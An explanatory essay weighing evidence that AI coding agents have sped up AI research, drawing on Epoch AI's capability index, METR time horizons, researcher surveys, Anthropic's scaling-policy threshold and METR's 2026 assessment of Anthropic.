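If coding agents have made the leading laboratories much faster, their models should be improving faster too. Models are improving faster than they were in 2023, but the best-documented acceleration began in 2024, before coding agents were in common use. The evidence for a second acceleration is newer and comes mostly from one company's unreleased models.

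### Epoch AI's index and its timing

Any single benchmark is useful for only a short time. Early models score near zero and later ones near 100%, and at either end the scores hardly distinguish one model from another. The ECI gets around this by combining nearly 40 benchmarks, which lets Epoch AI follow progress over longer periods. It gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness α. It then looks for the values that make this formula fit the recorded scores best:

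expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1. A model with a capability of 130 should score 12%, one with 150 should score 50%, and one with 190 should score 98%. Models more capable than that all score close to 100%, so separating them takes a harder benchmark. Epoch AI can also compare two models tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models were tested on both.

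The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, roughly 90% faster. Epoch AI warns that the values before 2023 are very uncertain. In a later update, with data to the start of September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024.

Claude Code came out in February 2025, ten months after the acceleration. Researchers were already copying code snippets from chatbots in 2024, but it is hard to believe that this nearly doubled the pace of the whole industry. The line also doesn't visibly bend after agents arrived.

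### What else changed in 2024

OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Companies use reinforcement learning to train such models to work through a problem in many steps before answering. Epoch AI tested several curves by how well each predicted results not used to fit it. On three of four measures of progress, two separate straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast.

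The fit doesn't prove that reasoning training caused the acceleration, since reasoning models are also newer and had larger budgets. Training compute had been growing steadily for years, which can't explain a sudden change of pace. But reinforcement learning probably started with a small share of the budget, so companies could multiply their spending on it much faster than their total spending. If that caused part of the acceleration, the benefit should shrink once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the budget.

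### Could a straight line hide a research speedup?

The index depends on more than researchers' work. Cunningham and colleagues use a calibration in which a 1% rise in either training compute or algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points. If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency triples, compute adds 9 points a year (6.5 × ln 4) and efficiency adds 7 (6.5 × ln 3). The total of 16 is close to the observed rate.

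Suppose coding agents had doubled research effort overnight. In the earlier example of such a tool, efficiency rose fivefold in the first year instead of threefold, and 3.4-fold in the second. The index would gain about 19.5 points in the first year and 17 in the second, before its gains returned to about 16 points a year. A few extra points in one year would be easy to miss. Epoch AI's confidence interval for a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, runs from 151.5 to 158.4, and although a trend through many models is more precise, the difference could still go unnoticed. A tool that raised research effort by 13%, the estimate for threefold faster coding, would add less than a point a year.

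Without agents, progress might also have slowed as ideas got harder to find or the gains from reasoning training ran out. The straight line is therefore evidence against a very large effect on publicly available models, but not against a moderate one.

### Time horizons

METR's *time horizon* is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR times people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against task length.

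METR originally found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months. It suspected that the doubling time had fallen to three to five months since 2024, but had only six models to go on. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the 2026 revision of the test, reports that METR added longer tasks, removed flawed ones, and again found much faster doubling from 2024 onwards. Epoch AI dates that acceleration to October 2024, which is also before Claude Code.

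Figures that Anthropic quotes for its own models show no further acceleration after agents arrived. The time horizon was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. It doubled 4.5 times in the first year and 3 times in the second, but three uncertain estimates can't establish a slowdown.

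METR's tasks are too short to measure more recent models precisely. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, which is near the limit of what its tasks can measure. Suppose the best horizon was 12 hours in March 2026. By November it would be 48 hours if it doubled every four months, and 192 hours if it doubled every two. METR would need longer tasks to tell these rates apart, and they are expensive to build because each one takes days of paid work by skilled people.

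### Estimates of the speedup itself

People have also tried to directly estimate AI's effect on research. The last figure in the table is Ryan Greenblatt's estimate, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

| Date | Who | What the figure measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Four researchers at leading AI companies | Effect of AI on algorithmic progress at their company | 1.1 to 1.2 times |
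| 2025 | Participants in a METR forecasting pilot | Chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress by 2029 | 8% to 20% |
| March 2026 | Technical workers surveyed by METR | Value of their own work | 2 times, and 2.5 forecast for March 2027 |
| July 2026 | Kwa | Output of an Anthropic researcher, from coding agents alone | More than 2 times |
| 2026 | Greenblatt | Speedup he expected during 2026 | 1.15 to 1.3 times |

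The estimates conflict less than they seem to, because some measure each worker's productivity and others measure overall progress. Doubling each worker's productivity raises research effort by a factor of about 1.3 if labour has an exponent of 0.4 and the number of chips is fixed, which fits Greenblatt's range for progress. People often confuse productivity with progress. The forecasters who ran the late-2024 survey thought the answers were too high, partly because at least two respondents seemed not to distinguish their own productivity from their company's progress.

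Kwa bases his estimate on Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code and assumes that each line is as useful and concise as before, which is doubtful. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his modelling.

### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic has committed itself to watching for one particular speedup. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains the version in force since July 2026. Anthropic meets the threshold when two conditions hold:

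- Overall capabilities are improving, or Anthropic expects them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
- The cause is plausibly AI automating the research, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

This is a demanding test. Suppose capabilities are improving 1.9 times as fast as their past average, but the fastest sustained period was 20% above that average. The speedup is only 1.6 by the policy's measure. A company can therefore truthfully say both that AI has made its research much faster and that it hasn't reached the threshold.

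In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its case about automated research. METR thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample and its wording, and because it is generally hard to get accurate answers to such questions.

In its public risk report of August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI but put it below twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Nobody can measure the pace of progress well enough to tell 1.97 from 2, so the public wording made the result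 sound more certain than it was.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Later that month, the company put the speedup at 1.5 or more in its technical report on Claude Opus 5.5. By early November, it had warned in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

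### METR's look inside Anthropic

The strongest evidence of a recent acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic supplied free model use.

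METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This result depends partly on models the public has never used. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) lists three such models, which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a one-time jump at Mythos in an otherwise unchanged trend. That may explain why Epoch AI's index looked steady up to September.

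The estimate depends on METR's choices of method. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the Anthropic-only figure the better guide.

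The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, a limitation that Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) takes from METR's report. If Anthropic's scores rose by 14 points a year before and rise by 27 now, the ratio is 1.9, but it falls to 1.5 if the normal rate was 18. The index also consists of tasks with easily checked answers, so it could exaggerate progress at messier work.

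METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanation. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before, AI alone would have made it 1.8 times as fast. METR also thinks that other factors played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Most of today's acceleration can therefore be attributed to AI only if those factors have since faded or AI's contribution has grown much larger than theirs. METR believes this, but Anthropic removed METR's reasons from the public version.

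Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR's researchers disagreed on some points, and they write that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgment more than usual. METR's independence and access make its judgment more credible than a company's own claim, and it had previously been sceptical of such claims. In a separate review of the August risk report, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the threshold.

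Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In a statement reproduced in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised that Anthropic would share its own analysis in the coming weeks.

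### How much faster would researchers have to be?

Doubling the pace of AI progress would require researchers to become far more than twice as productive, because progress also depends on training compute and experiments still need chips. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates that researchers would have to be about ten times as productive.

The next table applies the same calculation to the numbers above, on the assumption that compute still adds 9 points a year, algorithms used to add 7, and labour has an exponent of 0.4 in research effort.

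| Gain in labour | Gain in research effort | Points a year | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 16 | 1 |
| 2 times | 1.3 times | 18 | 1.1 times |
| 4 times | 1.7 times | 21 | 1.3 times |
| 12 times | 2.7 times | 28 | 1.8 times |
| 20 times | 3.3 times | 33 | 2 times |

These gains are the minimum, because the table doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find. Cotra does account for that, but gives labour a slightly larger exponent of one-half.

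In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Cotra notes that this is close to her estimate of ten. The match only weakly supports her estimate, since METR regards the polls as very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and programmers have overestimated their gains before.

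METR's central estimate is hard to reconcile with the trials and output studies, which suggest that professionals produced 1.2 to 2 times as much with AI in early 2026. By the table's estimates, a gain of that size would speed up progress by at most about a tenth. Part of the gap is probably real, because Anthropic's staff use newer models, use them far more, and know them better than most people do. AI could also have made experiments more efficient, for example by finding faster code or avoiding failed runs, which the table leaves out. The rest of the gap could mean that AI caused less of the acceleration than METR believes, or that the index overstates the acceleration. The low end of METR's range, a pace of 1.3, would require a fourfold gain in labour, which is much easier to believe.

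Whether progress will speed up further depends on the strength of the feedback loop, which can't be inferred from a single year's growth. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times and isn't confident of this.

Outsiders will be able to check part of METR's finding if Anthropic releases the new models. Epoch AI could then score them on its own index and see whether they are as far above the old trend as Anthropic's figures imply. Measuring how much of the rise came from AI would take a separate trial that assigns research teams to either older or newer models.
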